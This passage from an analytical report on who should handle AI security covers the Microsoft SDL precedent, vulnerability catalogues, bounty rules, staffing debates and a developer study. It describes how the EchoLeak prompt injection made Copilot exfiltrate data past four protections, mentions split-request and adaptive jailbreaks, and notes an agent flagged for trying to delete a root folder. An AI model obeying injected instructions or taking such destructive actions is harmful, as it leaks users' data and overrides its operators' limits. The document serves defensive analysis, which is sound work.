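Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle is probably the best precedent for handling a serious security problem by changing a company's routine work. In July 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. It exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server software, for which Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier. Other worms followed, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features.

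Microsoft then stopped development of Windows. By Gates's account, more than 8,500 engineers paused their normal work to search the code for security flaws, and the review took nearly twice the planned 30 days and cost over $100 million. In 2004 the company made the main steps compulsory for most of its products and called them the Security Development Lifecycle. Developers took security training, drew up threat models during design, ran scanning tools on their code and had to pass a final review before release.

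Microsoft counted 119 vulnerabilities disclosed in Windows XP in the first year after its release and 66 in Windows Vista, the first version of Windows to go through the whole process, a fall of 45%. For its database product SQL Server, it counted 34 over three years in the 2000 edition and 3 over the same length of time in the 2005 edition, a fall of 91%. These are the company's own figures, and the number of flaws disclosed depends on how many people are looking for them. More researchers were probably looking in 2007 than in 2002, which would tend to hide an improvement. Windows also changed in other ways between the two versions, which may explain part of the fall.

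The precedent supports the claim about organisations better than the claim about adversarial prompts. A large company did make security part of ordinary development without creating a separate profession for buffer overflows. But its engineers knew how to repair a buffer overflow, and each repair permanently removed a flaw. Prompt injection can't be removed from the email assistant by searching its code for flaws to repair. The precedent also depended on a chief executive willing to stop work on the company's main product, which few CISOs have the authority to do.

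Microsoft extended its own process to AI. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a machine learning supplement to the "bug bar", the scale the company uses to sort reported flaws by severity. Microsoft (2023) later added three categories of AI vulnerability to the scale. One of them, "inference manipulation", covers attacks, including prompt injection, that change a model's response to a request without changing the model. The extension shows that the process could accommodate AI, but how well it works is still unclear because Microsoft has not published a fall in AI vulnerabilities comparable to its figures for Vista.

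### Stretching the shared catalogues

Security teams at different companies use shared catalogues to tell each other what they have seen. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains one called ATT&CK, which numbers each technique attackers use. An analyst who finds a known technique in the logs can look up how others detected it. MITRE's ATLAS applies the same format to attacks on AI systems.

Microsoft used ATLAS numbers to describe how companies hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button sent the visitor's assistant a request to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. No passwords or files were at risk, and many security teams would not have thought to look for biased product recommendations, but the ATLAS numbers gave them a standard way to record the technique.

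OWASP did something similar with its Top 10, a list of the most serious web application risks that many developers learn early in their careers. It now publishes a separate list for applications built on language models, with prompt injection ranked first. Singh and colleagues matched the ten entries of the 2025 edition to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw. Nine had at least one counterpart. The tenth, misinformation, had none because it comes from what models generate and not from a mistake in the software. Prompt injection matched several entries, including the one for SQL injection and a newer one, CWE-1427, written for prompts to language models.

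Nine matches out of ten are weaker support for continuity than they seem, because the researchers were looking for the closest existing category. Prompt injection shares a category with SQL injection, but that does not mean the same remedy works for both. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, a researcher who works with OWASP, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a London security conference in June.

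### EchoLeak

Individual flaws get numbers too, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, and since 2025 the numbered flaws have included prompt injections in major products. The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their company's email, files and chats. The research group Aim Labs discovered the flaw and described it in Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

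The attack began with an email from outside the company, which the employee did not have to open. When they later asked Copilot about a topic that the email appeared to cover, Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine documents. The email's instructions led the model to put the most sensitive information it had been given into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker.

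Microsoft had four protections in the way, and the researchers got past all of them:

| Protection | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for prompt injection in incoming content | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removes links to outside websites from Copilot's answers | It missed a less common way of writing a link |
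| A browser rule that loads images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request |
| References that show which documents Copilot used | The email contained an instruction never to refer to it |

The second and third failures are ordinary web flaws that a web tester would know how to look for and a developer can correct in code. The first and fourth depend on how a language model handles text. The attack required both kinds, because the injected instruction needed a way to send data out, and the web flaws were of little use to an outsider who could not influence what Copilot wrote. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence for the Carnegie Mellon claim that one team should test the model and the software together.

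The attack's novelty is less certain. Ravia calls it the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application, meaning that it needed no specific action by the victim. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, described it in a blog post as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar attack on Copilot itself. In February 2024 a researcher told Microsoft about an email that made Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide the results in a link, which the victim then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, so the earlier fix had blocked one form of the attack without removing the underlying weakness.

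The official record of EchoLeak shows that such a flaw fits standard severity scoring awkwardly. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two scores for it: 9.3, or "critical", from Microsoft and 7.5, or "high", from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both include the same exploitability rating, 3.9, but differ on impact. Microsoft rated the impact at 4.7 because it assumed slight damage to the accuracy of data and harm beyond the flawed component. When harm spreads in this way, the standard also multiplies the sum of the two ratings by 1.08, which brings Microsoft's score to 9.3. The US score includes neither assumption, so its impact rating is 3.6 and its total is 7.5. In effect, the two scores differ on whether the company's data counts as part of Copilot.

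The flaw was also hard to classify. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's copy of the record, lists it as command injection. The current version of the record uses a broader category, for output containing special elements that another program acts on. That category fits the disguised image link reasonably well but hardly fits the email, which consisted of ordinary sentences.

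The record shows no known exploitation, and according to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Ravia also says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no setting on the customer's side could have prevented the attack. Aim sells guardrails, which he recommends as protection. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, where Copilot runs, so customers had nothing to install. A customer's security team could do little more than assess whether the company had been exposed and limit what Copilot could search in future, much as with a flaw in any other cloud service.

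### Which prompt injections count as vulnerabilities

EchoLeak got a number because data left the company. Suppliers often reject reports of prompt injection when the injection has no such result. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, explains why in the rules of its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. GitHub knows that text hidden in a bug report can influence its coding assistant, and it does not pay for proof of this alone. A report may qualify if it shows a concrete security effect, such as access to another customer's code or an action that skipped a required confirmation.

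Microsoft took a similar position in a dispute with John Russell, a security engineer who reported four problems in Copilot. According to the security firm TecnetOne, Microsoft replied that the behaviour crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session and gave no unauthorised access to data. Russell regarded any manipulation of the assistant beyond its intended limits as a security concern.

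Google went further in October 2025, when it launched an AI bounty that excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still encourages researchers to report these as problems with content, and the programme pays for some of the effects an injection can have, such as unauthorised changes to a victim's account. By contrast, 0DIN, a bounty programme devoted to AI, accepts prompt injection as its own category, with a severity from low to high.

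The suppliers' rule is a sensible way to spend bounty money, because anyone can get a model to write something odd, and a programme that paid for every example would face endless claims. It also fits the advice to assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed and to limit the damage. But it moves part of the risk to customers without recording it anywhere. A security team that judges a product by its CVE numbers will see the injections that crossed a boundary in the supplier's product, but not the many that could cross one after the customer connects the assistant to its own payment system.

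GitHub's rules also rely heavily on human approval. If a developer accepts a change that the assistant proposes, GitHub treats the outcome as the developer's decision, even if hidden text influenced the proposal. The developers of the first product the IBM testers attacked made a similar argument, saying that anyone who tagged a bug report had consented to whatever the agent did next. Their argument is much weaker than GitHub's, because the person tagging a report approves actions that have not happened yet, based on text they may not be able to see, whereas a developer reviewing a finished change can at least see the new code. A reviewer can still overlook a subtle flaw, particularly if they have no reason to suspect the report that led to it.

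### Separate institutions for AI flaws

Disagreements of this kind are one reason some researchers want separate institutions. Sinha and colleagues also record the view opposed to their own, that AI systems and software are different in kind. Its supporters propose new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bounty programmes with their own rules and expectations. They also fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on AI red teaming while the technology is still changing quickly. Some people, including the AI red-teaming researcher Sander Schulhoff, also argue for different staff.

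Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, because attackers take the easiest route through both. Attackers' behaviour is a good reason to test the whole system together, but it does not make the flaws alike. Sinha and colleagues themselves describe AI models as opaque, hard to predict and open to attacks without known fixes, and they recommend longer disclosure timelines for flaws that nobody can patch. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) also notes that AI vulnerabilities often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair. Several of the Carnegie Mellon authors have an institutional interest in the question, since they work at the university's Software Engineering Institute, which has run a disclosure centre for ordinary software since 1988.

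Separate centres would complicate the reporting of flaws that involve both AI and conventional software. EchoLeak combined a prompt injection with two web flaws, so its finders would have had to send it to both centres or guess which half mattered more. The training-data flaw that reappeared in Google's models needed better coordination between suppliers, but an existing centre could provide that if it hired people who understood models. Separate bounties are easier to defend, because a jailbreak that produces offensive text requires different judges and evidence from a stolen mailbox. However, a separate bounty does not settle which flaws should qualify, since Google's programme and 0DIN's are both dedicated to AI but treat prompt injection in opposite ways.

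## The view that adversarial prompts need different specialists

Schulhoff makes the bluntest argument for different staff in his blog post *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. He repeated it in a December 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a public prompt injection competition that collected more than 600,000 adversarial prompts. His slogan is "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain", and he thinks companies have given the problem to people who don't know this.

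### From the slogan to the job advertisement

He does not set the argument out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. When a developer fixes a bug in ordinary software, the bug is almost certainly gone.
2. When somebody fixes a model after a successful adversarial prompt, the weakness is almost certainly still there.
3. Security staff learned their trade on ordinary software, so they overlook what a user can trick a model into doing and trust fixes that do not hold.
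4. People who have done research on AI models already know this and can judge what a model might do.
5. A company that deploys AI therefore needs someone who understands models deeply, and that person is more likely to be an AI researcher than a traditional security worker.

Schulhoff puts both certainties at 99.99%, as a figure of speech rather than a measurement. The claim about ordinary software holds for a flaw like the one in the online shop, where the parameterised query removes the cause. It is weaker where a developer only filters inputs, as the makers of most of the agents in Adversa AI's survey did with system commands. The claim about models has better support. Schulhoff's example is Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Outsiders reported a prompt injection, Perplexity announced a fix, the attack still worked, and then the same thing happened again. Microsoft's Copilot fits the pattern,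 since EchoLeak followed the repair of a similar flaw.

But a company that rents its model usually changes the software around it rather than trying to fix the model, and those changes can last. Schulhoff himself gives the example of MathGPT, a website that solved maths problems by asking a language model to write code and then running the code on the same server as the site. A user got the model to write code that revealed the site's secret key for OpenAI's service. Running the code in a container, an isolated environment with nothing in it worth stealing, would have prevented this, and Schulhoff calls prompt injection in that design "completely solved". That is a little too strong, because a container protects only as well as it is configured, but checking the configuration is normal work for a penetration tester.

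He says he has repeatedly seen security staff look at a system like MathGPT without asking what happens if a user tricks the model, a question that comes before any thought of the container. He gives no count, and he adds that most practitioners now realise AI brings something new. The staff he describes are missing a simple point, which is that the model may output any text, so the rest of the system should treat its output as hostile. An engineer who has spent years distrusting what users type could probably learn that in an afternoon, though learning how easily a particular model can be tricked takes longer.

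Schulhoff's conclusion is more moderate than his slogan. The post describes the right person as "probably not a classical security person, but rather an AI researcher", but it also tells companies to hire an expert or retrain their security team. On Lenny's Podcast he said that he leans towards the AI researcher but that a company needs both. He sells the retraining through a course that has taught more than 1,000 professionals, and he recommends it for people with little or no background in AI. He therefore has an interest in saying both that the subject is hard and that a short course can teach it.

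One of his mistakes suggests that skill in attacking models is not enough either. He said in the post and the interview that CaMeL, a Google design that limits what an agent can do with untrusted text, fails to stop an attack when a task needs permission to both read and send mail. In February 2026 he added a note to the post saying he had mischaracterised CaMeL and that this attack does not work against it. He had spent years studying attacks and still misjudged a defence that depends heavily on permissions, a traditional security subject.

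### What the specialist would do differently

Suppose a penetration tester sends the email assistant an instruction to forward recent invoices, and the assistant ignores it. The tester may record the attack as blocked. A specialist would want to know whether the model also refuses variations, such as the same request in Italian or split across two messages. Schulhoff describes attackers who got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help with a cyberattack partly by splitting the job into requests that each looked legitimate.

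The specialist would also know that how reliably a model refuses one kind of request is a poor guide to how it will handle another. A CISO who has watched a model refuse every question about explosives might expect it to be equally careful with the invoices. But while a supplier can train a model never to explain how to build a bomb, an email assistant has to send some emails, so it must learn when sending is wrong, which Schulhoff considers much harder.

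Another skill is designing adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the wording after each refusal, sometimes using another model to rewrite the prompt. Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic broke a range of defences this way. Good penetration testers adapt too, but most have had less practice at judging which changes tend to work on a language model.

Security specialists disagree about how much mathematics this work requires. In a panel discussion, InfoQ's *Security in the Machine Age*, the AI security researcher Igor Maljkovic calls a deep understanding of AI and its mathematical foundations essential. Vijay Dilwale, a security consultant on the same panel, says security engineers need not be machine learning experts as long as they know how AI systems fail in practice, which they learn by breaking them on purpose. Microsoft's experience supports Dilwale's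 view, at least for attacks. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) conclude that testers do not have to compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. Simple prompts and attacks on the whole system usually worked better than gradient-based attacks. Maljkovic's point is stronger when a company has to judge a new defence, because somebody must work out whether a failure comes from the model's architecture or from careless implementation.

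### Buying a filter

Schulhoff's main example of inexperience, which he calls somewhat speculative, is a CISO buying a guardrail. Some of the numbers here are invented. The CISO has heard about prompt injection and asks a vendor for help. The vendor runs an automated tool against the company's models and finds 3,000 prompts that make them produce hate speech, bad advice to customers or instructions for weapons. The alarmed CISO asks what to do, and the vendor offers a guardrail. The vendor repeats the 3,000 prompts with the guardrail on, which blocks 2,970 of them, or 99%, and the CISO signs a large contract.

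The first number the CISO misreads is the 3,000 working attacks, which would be a catastrophe in a scan of ordinary software. According to Schulhoff, these tools succeed against every current language model, including those the leading laboratories run themselves, so the total mostly reflects how long the vendor ran the tool. It also doesn't measure damage. None of the prompts made the system send an invoice, and a user who wants offensive text can get it from a public chatbot.

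The 99% figure is more misleading. The tool wrote its prompts to get past the model when there was no guardrail, so nobody has yet tried to get past the guardrail. A real attacker would reword a refused attack, and the 30 prompts that got through would be a good place to start.

Schulhoff gives a different, less convincing explanation of the error. He says no vendor could test enough prompts for a 99% figure to be statistically significant, because a model like GPT-5 accepts so many possible prompts (a one followed by a million zeros). But the size of a population has little effect on how well a random sample represents it, which is why pollsters need about the same sample size for a large country as for a small one. If the 3,000 prompts were a random sample of what attackers will send, the 99% would be accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. They are not a random sample, and testing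 ten times as many prompts of the same kind would not fix that.

An experienced buyer would ask for a different kind of trial. Independent testers would receive a copy of the email assistant, with a fake invoice in the mailbox, and have two days to extract the invoice. They would try with and without the guardrail, change their attack after each refusal, and use every language in which the company receives mail. Schulhoff says people in the industry have told him that some products barely work outside English, though he does not name them. The buyer would also run ordinary mail through the guardrail. If it wrongly blocked 1% of 10,000 legitimate messages a day, staff would have to retrieve 100 of them daily.

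Antivirus buyers will recognize some of this, since antivirus software also performs best on samples its maker has already seen. A careful CISO might realize without help that the 99% figure is misleading. The 3,000 figure is harder to judge, because ordinary security work gives buyers no reason to expect every competing product to fail the same test. Schulhoff has a commercial interest here, since his team sells red-teaming engagements and security advice that compete with guardrails for the same money.

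### The security engineer at DEF CON

A contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 provides some direct evidence of how security people adjust. Participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in WildGuard, the filter that protected it. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people produced 200 reports in two days. The judges sent most of the reports back at the first stage, most often because a report showed one working example of an already known kind of failure.

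Their reason was statistical. Suppose a filter's documentation gives its miss rate as one harmful prompt in 200. At that rate, a hacker who tries 300 prompts has a 78% chance of getting at least one through, so one success does not contradict the documentation. But if the hacker chooses 100 prompts in advance and ten get through, when none or one would be expected, something is wrong. The contest's software logged every prompt, which stopped entrants from reporting only their successes.

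McGregor and colleagues follow one entrant, "the security engineer", whom they consider representative. He first submitted a series of single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. The judges then introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts and received many jailbreaks. After the first day they stopped paying for jailbreaks, which frustrated him again. After several conversations with the judges, he demonstrated systematic failures and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. He earned $2,350 of the $7,400 that the contest paid, almost a third.

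His first reports support Schulhoff's claim that ordinary security habits can mislead people about models. His winnings suggest that a capable security engineer can change those habits in two days with experts at the next table. Both inferences are based largely on one person, although several other entrants also learned to write good reports.

The judges' standard would not suit every company. They were asking whether OLMo's documentation was wrong, and one success proves little about that. The company with the email assistant needs to know whether an outsider can get its invoices. For that company, one working email is a serious finding whatever the average failure rate, so the hackers were right to treat a single success as significant.

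While reading the contest reports, the judges also discovered a fairly ordinary mistake. The organisers had connected WildGuard too permissively. When it detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier than inserting a guaranteed refusal would have.

### A separate system for reporting AI flaws

The contest tested a reporting system that Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) had proposed in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* as an alternative to the one for software vulnerabilities. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model maker's stated intent and scope, whether or not it helps an attacker. At DEF CON, for example, an entrant with a background in testing neural networks showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. OLMo's documentation had implied that the model supported all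 common uses, so the organisers changed it to exclude legal advice.

Cattell and colleagues note that everyone expects models to make mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns nothing new from one message that gets through, but does learn something from an easy method for getting messages through. They add that models don't have distinct exploited and unexploited states, and that fixing a model may mean retraining it or redefining its purpose. Customers of an online model often can't tell which version they are using, so a problem may be impossible to reproduce after the maker changes something.

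Under their scheme, the maker publishes a detailed statement of intent and scope. A user who finds a flaw submits prompts and outputs that demonstrate it, the maker accepts or rejects the report, and an independent panel hears appeals. Accepted flaws get a number similar to a CVE number, and the samples are used again to test later versions. *Building Trust* (2024) also proposes such a number, assigned by a neutral body.

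These reasons apply better to biased answers and bad advice than to stolen mail. When an assistant sends invoices to a stranger, the exploited state is clear enough. Cattell and colleagues note that prompt-injection flaws in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, have received ordinary CVE numbers. Their scheme would also let a maker avoid reports by narrowing the stated scope. In one of their sample statements, prompt injection is out of scope for a model without protections. They would bring widely adopted uses back into scope, which only partly solves the problem.

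Another argument is that the two professions know too little about each other's work. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) gives the example of a weakness that many machine learning classifiers share. Assigning it a CVE number would have puzzled the researchers who found it, because they had known about it for years. The number would not have helped anyone warn the affected companies either, since no list showed which products used which algorithms.

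Researchers have since tried to connect the two systems. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws. The forms had between four and 20 required fields, and only three allowed anonymous reports. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, they built a form that accepts every kind of flaw and can send one report to several developers and coordinators. Majumdar and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which Meta, for instance, would subscribe to all reports tagged with the name of one of its models. Longpre and colleagues, two of whom work at CERT, the Carnegie Mellon disclosure centre, designed their form to work with the existing centres rather than replace them.

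### How Microsoft and Google staffed their teams

Both companies built their AI red teams on conventional security. According to Ray's 2024 article on Microsoft's news site, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the company's AI red team in 2018 from cybersecurity experts. Meanwhile, another employee, Forough Poursabzi, was leading studies of whether generative AI could do harm even without an attacker. The two groups joined forces and added a neuroscientist, a linguist, a national security specialist and others. Team members speak 17 languages and work separately from the people who build the products. They pass the problems they find to a measurement team, which evaluates how serious they are.

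These hires only loosely match Schulhoff's AI researcher. Microsoft broadened the team mainly because it had broadened the job to include biased, offensive and false output. A linguist may well help with security too, since attackers can translate their prompts, but Ray does not suggest that the original security staff had failed at prompt injection.

According to MediaPost, Google considers traditional red teams a good starting point but found that attacks on AI systems quickly become complex. Google describes its dedicated AI red team as closely aligned with its traditional red teams but with the AI expertise these attacks require. Google Cloud gives another reason for hiring specialists. Conventional defences draw on a long record of past breaches, but real attacks on AI had been rare, so defenders had to work out for themselves what attackers might try. That reason will weaken as campaigns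 like the one Barracuda analysed become more common. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team*, Fabian (2026) writes that AI is transforming how Google's red teams work but that their mission is still to prepare organisations for real attackers.

Microsoft and Google are an imperfect guide for other companies because they develop models as well as use them. They need people who can test a model in depth and tell its developers how to improve it. A retailer that rents a model can't retrain it, so it has less use for someone whose main skill is knowing how to retrain models.

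### Kind or proportion

For a company like that retailer, the disagreement with the Carnegie Mellon researchers, who want AI expertise added to existing security teams, is mostly about how much of each kind of expertise it needs. Either side's advice would lead it to have security and AI experts work together. Schulhoff tells companies to concentrate their tests on the points where a model connects to other software, and he says most of the prompt-injection vulnerabilities he sees come from poor ordinary security, such as badly restricted access to data. Google Cloud also advises red teams to work with both security and AI experts.

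Work on the model itself is still different in kind from ordinary security work. Nobody has a reliable way to make a language model resist adversarial prompts, and Schulhoff thinks only AI researchers will find one. He said on Lenny's Podcast that in the short term only cybersecurity professionals can do much about the problem, largely by making sure that systems have the right permissions. Most companies have to protect what they are deploying now, so under his own division of labour, security staff would do most of the work at these companies and the laboratories would do the research.

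How much AI expertise those staff need probably depends on what the company builds or buys. If its agent reads email from strangers and pays suppliers, the company needs someone who can run adaptive tests whenever the model or its tools change. If it has bought a single assistant, a few days of a specialist's time during design and purchase may be enough. Neither side has counted the flaws that a specialist would catch and a penetration tester would miss, so any ratio of specialists to penetration testers is a guess. Few companies could hire many specialists in any case. Ray calls expert red teamers a limited resource, and Microsoft has released some of its testing tools, including PyRIT, so that security professionals and machine learning engineers elsewhere can look for risks in their own systems.

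## The view that builders, suppliers and business owners should carry the work

Few companies can hire AI specialists, and most security teams are already short of people, so some practitioners think others should do most of the work. They argue that only a model's supplier can change the model, that the team building a product decides how much damage a tricked model can do, and that many AI systems have too little at stake to need specialist staff. A company can accept one of these arguments without the others, and each leaves the security team a different job.

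### What only the supplier can change

Schulhoff, who thinks AI researchers should work on adversarial prompts, also argues that the responsibility lies with the companies that supply the models. He says a company that puts a rented chatbot on its website can't stop the model from writing instructions for a weapon, because "only labs can prevent harmful information generation from the models they build". If the best researchers at the leading laboratories can't make a model resist adversarial prompts, he says, engineers at ordinary companies won't manage it either. In interviews from 2020, many companies already expected suppliers to provide the security.

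Suppliers can also distribute a repair quickly. When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, every Copilot customer had the fix at once.

But making the supplier responsible for the model does not remove the customer's risk, because nobody can fully repair the model at present. If a supplier cut the success rate of a hostile email from 2% to 0.1%, an attacker could often make up for it by sending more emails. The supplier also doesn't know whether an outside address belongs to the customer's accountant or to a thief.

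Some suppliers also pass work back to their customers. Eykholt and colleagues tested an agent-building platform at IBM. Its developers had seen it as a place to experiment, and assumed that users would add safeguards before putting an agent into real use. A customer could easily assume that a commercial platform already had those safeguards.

### What the product team connects

The developers or IT staff who build or configure a system choose which data the model can read and which tools it can call. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre focuses much of its advice on this stage. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the centre recommends safeguards outside the model, such as keeping privileged tools away from a model that processes email from outsiders. If an email assistant has no tool for sending mail, a stranger's hidden instruction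 can still distort a summary, but it can't make the assistant send out invoices. A security reviewer who arrives a week before launch can ask for that tool to be removed, but by then this may mean redesigning the product.

This argument is good on who is able to do the work but weaker on who has an incentive to do it. The tools that make an assistant dangerous are often the ones that make it useful, and managers usually reward a product team for usefulness. Companies have the same problem with payments, so they normally don't let one employee both request and approve a large one. Steve Wilson of Exabeam, a security vendor, told the magazine that agents resemble insider threats more than ordinary software components. If he is right, someone outside the product team should review the access the team gives its agents.

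### Deployments with little at stake

Schulhoff thinks adversarial prompts are no concern in 99% of company deployments. He has not counted them, but he describes three kinds of system that he considers safe. Each is safe only under certain conditions:

| System | Schulhoff's reason for not worrying | What somebody has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no tools or databases | A user could get the same harmful text from a public chatbot | Nobody has since connected it to customer records or a refund system |
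| Chatbot that searches company data | Users can retrieve only what they already have permission to see | Permissions are correct, outsiders can't add text to the data, and answers can't send data out |
| Agent that writes and runs code | The code runs in an isolated environment with no access to outside data | The isolation works |

His argument is strongest for the chatbot, although a user who tricks it into writing hate speech may still embarrass the company. Bad advice to customers can also be costly, but Schulhoff classes errors a model makes without being tricked as a problem of safety or capability, which would leave them to the business owner.

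Schulhoff is too confident about search. His only condition is that the company set its data permissions properly, which would not have stopped EchoLeak because Copilot searched material the employee had permission to read. The last two checks for search in the table are added to his condition to address that kind of attack.

It is hard to know whether the isolation around code works. The IBM staff tested two products that ran code inside containers, and in both they could reach things they should not have been able to reach. A company that never checked might have counted either product among the safe 99%.

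None of these checks requires a researcher who understands how a model works internally. A penetration tester or cloud engineer could do most of them, but would have to repeat them whenever someone connected a new tool or data source. The low-stakes argument is therefore a good reason not to hire a specialist for every chatbot, but it doesn't justify leaving out the security team.

Schulhoff himself says the argument fails for an agent that reads untrusted content and can act on it. In his example, which closely resembles the invoice attack, a user asks a Gmail assistant to read the day's messages and forward any operational ones to the user's chief of staff. The task requires reading strangers' mail and sending mail, so the assistant couldn't do it if the product team removed either ability.

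### Shared responsibility in the cloud

Companies have divided security work with suppliers before. In the cloud industry's shared-responsibility model, the provider protects the data centres, the hardware and the software that separates one customer from another, and the customer protects its own data, accounts and settings. The division depends on what the customer buys. A company that rents a bare virtual server is responsible for updating the operating system, while one that buys a finished email service mostly decides who can log in and what they can share.

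Microsoft's version for AI has three layers: the platform, which includes the model and the machines it runs on; the application, which connects the model to data and tools; and usage, which covers who uses the system and for what. A company that buys a finished assistant leaves most of the first two layers to the supplier. If it builds its own assistant on a rented model, it takes on the application layer itself.

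The division works well for an unpatched server or a weak password, because each is clearly one party's fault. Blame for prompt injection is harder to assign. In the email attack, the supplier's model follows hostile text in the customer's mailbox and does damage through permissions the customer granted, so each party can blame the other.

Eykholt and colleagues contrast the cloud arrangement with the habits of AI developers, who often leave security to the model, through vague instructions in its prompt, or to users who can't fully assess the risks. Neither should be responsible for security, because a model can't be held accountable for a failure and a user can't be expected to refuse a hidden instruction. Eykholt and colleagues would prefer that researchers supply ready-made protections, such as a hardened sandbox that developers can add with a simple call, so that developers don't have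 to become experts in prompt injection.

### Dividing the duties for one purchased assistant

Suppose the company's finance department buys the email assistant as a finished product. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on cyber risk, recommends a named business owner, technical owner and risk oversight owner for every significant use of AI, and a written map of who can approve, pause or restrict it. It wants CISOs to help define the controls without becoming the default owners of the business outcome. With the supplier added, and the security team in the oversight role, the duties might divide as follows:

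| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Train the model against known attacks, repair the hosted service, record the assistant's tool calls, announce changes to the model |
| Product team (here, the IT staff who configure the assistant) | Limit the mailboxes and tools it can use, block mail to unknown addresses, switch on logging |
| Business owner (the head of finance) | Decide whether it needs to send mail at all and which actions need a person's approval, accept the residual risk |
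| Security team | Set minimum conditions for launch, attack the assistant before launch, watch the logs, suspend it in an emergency |

The duty most likely to go unassigned is testing the assistant again after the supplier changes the model. Suppose the security team sends several hundred hostile emails before launch and none succeeds, so the head of finance accepts the remaining risk. Three months later the supplier replaces the model with one it has tested, but not with this company's mail, tools and settings. The IT staff have changed nothing, so their release process doesn't require a test. The head of finance still relies on the original result, and the security team tests new systems when asked. All four have done what the table requires, yet nobody knows whether the assistant still resists hostile emails as well as it did at launch.

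The company can close this gap by adding one line to the table. The contract could require the supplier to give notice of model changes, and the IT staff could be responsible for requesting a new test each time. If the supplier won't agree, the security team could repeat the test every month. The head of finance should probably pay for the monthly tests, since their department benefits from the assistant.

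Logs could also fail to reach the security operations centre, either because nobody switches on the logging the supplier offers or because the IT staff switch it on but nobody forwards the records. Eykholt and colleagues found that systems did not always log an agent's internal activity in the first place.

### How 35 developers handle the risks of agents

Interviews at IBM give some evidence on whether builders would do their share. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) spoke to 35 developers from different product teams, all of whom had dealt with risks in AI agents they were building for users. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their own product, then took one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes and consequences and the controls they used against each.

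Many of the developers were aware of security problems. Fourteen mentioned leaks of personal data or intellectual property, and ten mentioned attacks on the tools and data connected to an agent. They also described controls that would be hard for anyone else to add. Nine restricted the data or tools an agent could use, and eleven filtered its inputs or outputs. One team never let its agent combine a confidential sales database with Google Search, because the search service was not approved to receive the data. This supports the argument that product teams are best placed to limit the damage.

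However, they prioritized risks that threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users or clients' needs. Twenty-two of the 35 said that controls raised engineering costs, and twelve described a trade-off with the agent's performance. Fifteen described limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. One had to look for a workaround because a vulnerability in a tool they depended on was "not a priority" for the team that owned it.

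Some of this is a reasonable division of labour. A developer may be right to leave regulatory questions to the organisation, provided someone there has agreed to handle them. The vulnerable tool is more worrying, because the team left with the risk had no authority to remove it.

Developers also faced problems that good intentions alone would not have solved. Thirteen said they lacked mature controls, and ten struggled to assess the risks. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls used language models. Nine had put off work on risks under time pressure, especially when products or models changed faster than they could evaluate new safeguards. These delays make a missed retest more plausible.

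These are counts of developers who raised a subject in an interview, so the other 20 did not necessarily accept every risk as theirs. Lee and colleagues relied on what developers told them and studied one company, which had an AI ethics board and its own governance tools. They also recruited people with experience of addressing these risks, so developers elsewhere may well be less aware of the risks. On this evidence, builders can do much of the design work, but somebody else needs to insist on it when a risk doesn't threaten the product's success. In one case, IBM's cybersecurity team stepped in and flagged an agent for "trying to find and delete root folder".

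Outside pressure seems to help. Eleven developers considered the legal or financial penalties for breaking rules when they ranked risks, and the EU AI Act was among the rules that prompted them to act.

### What law and official commitments ask

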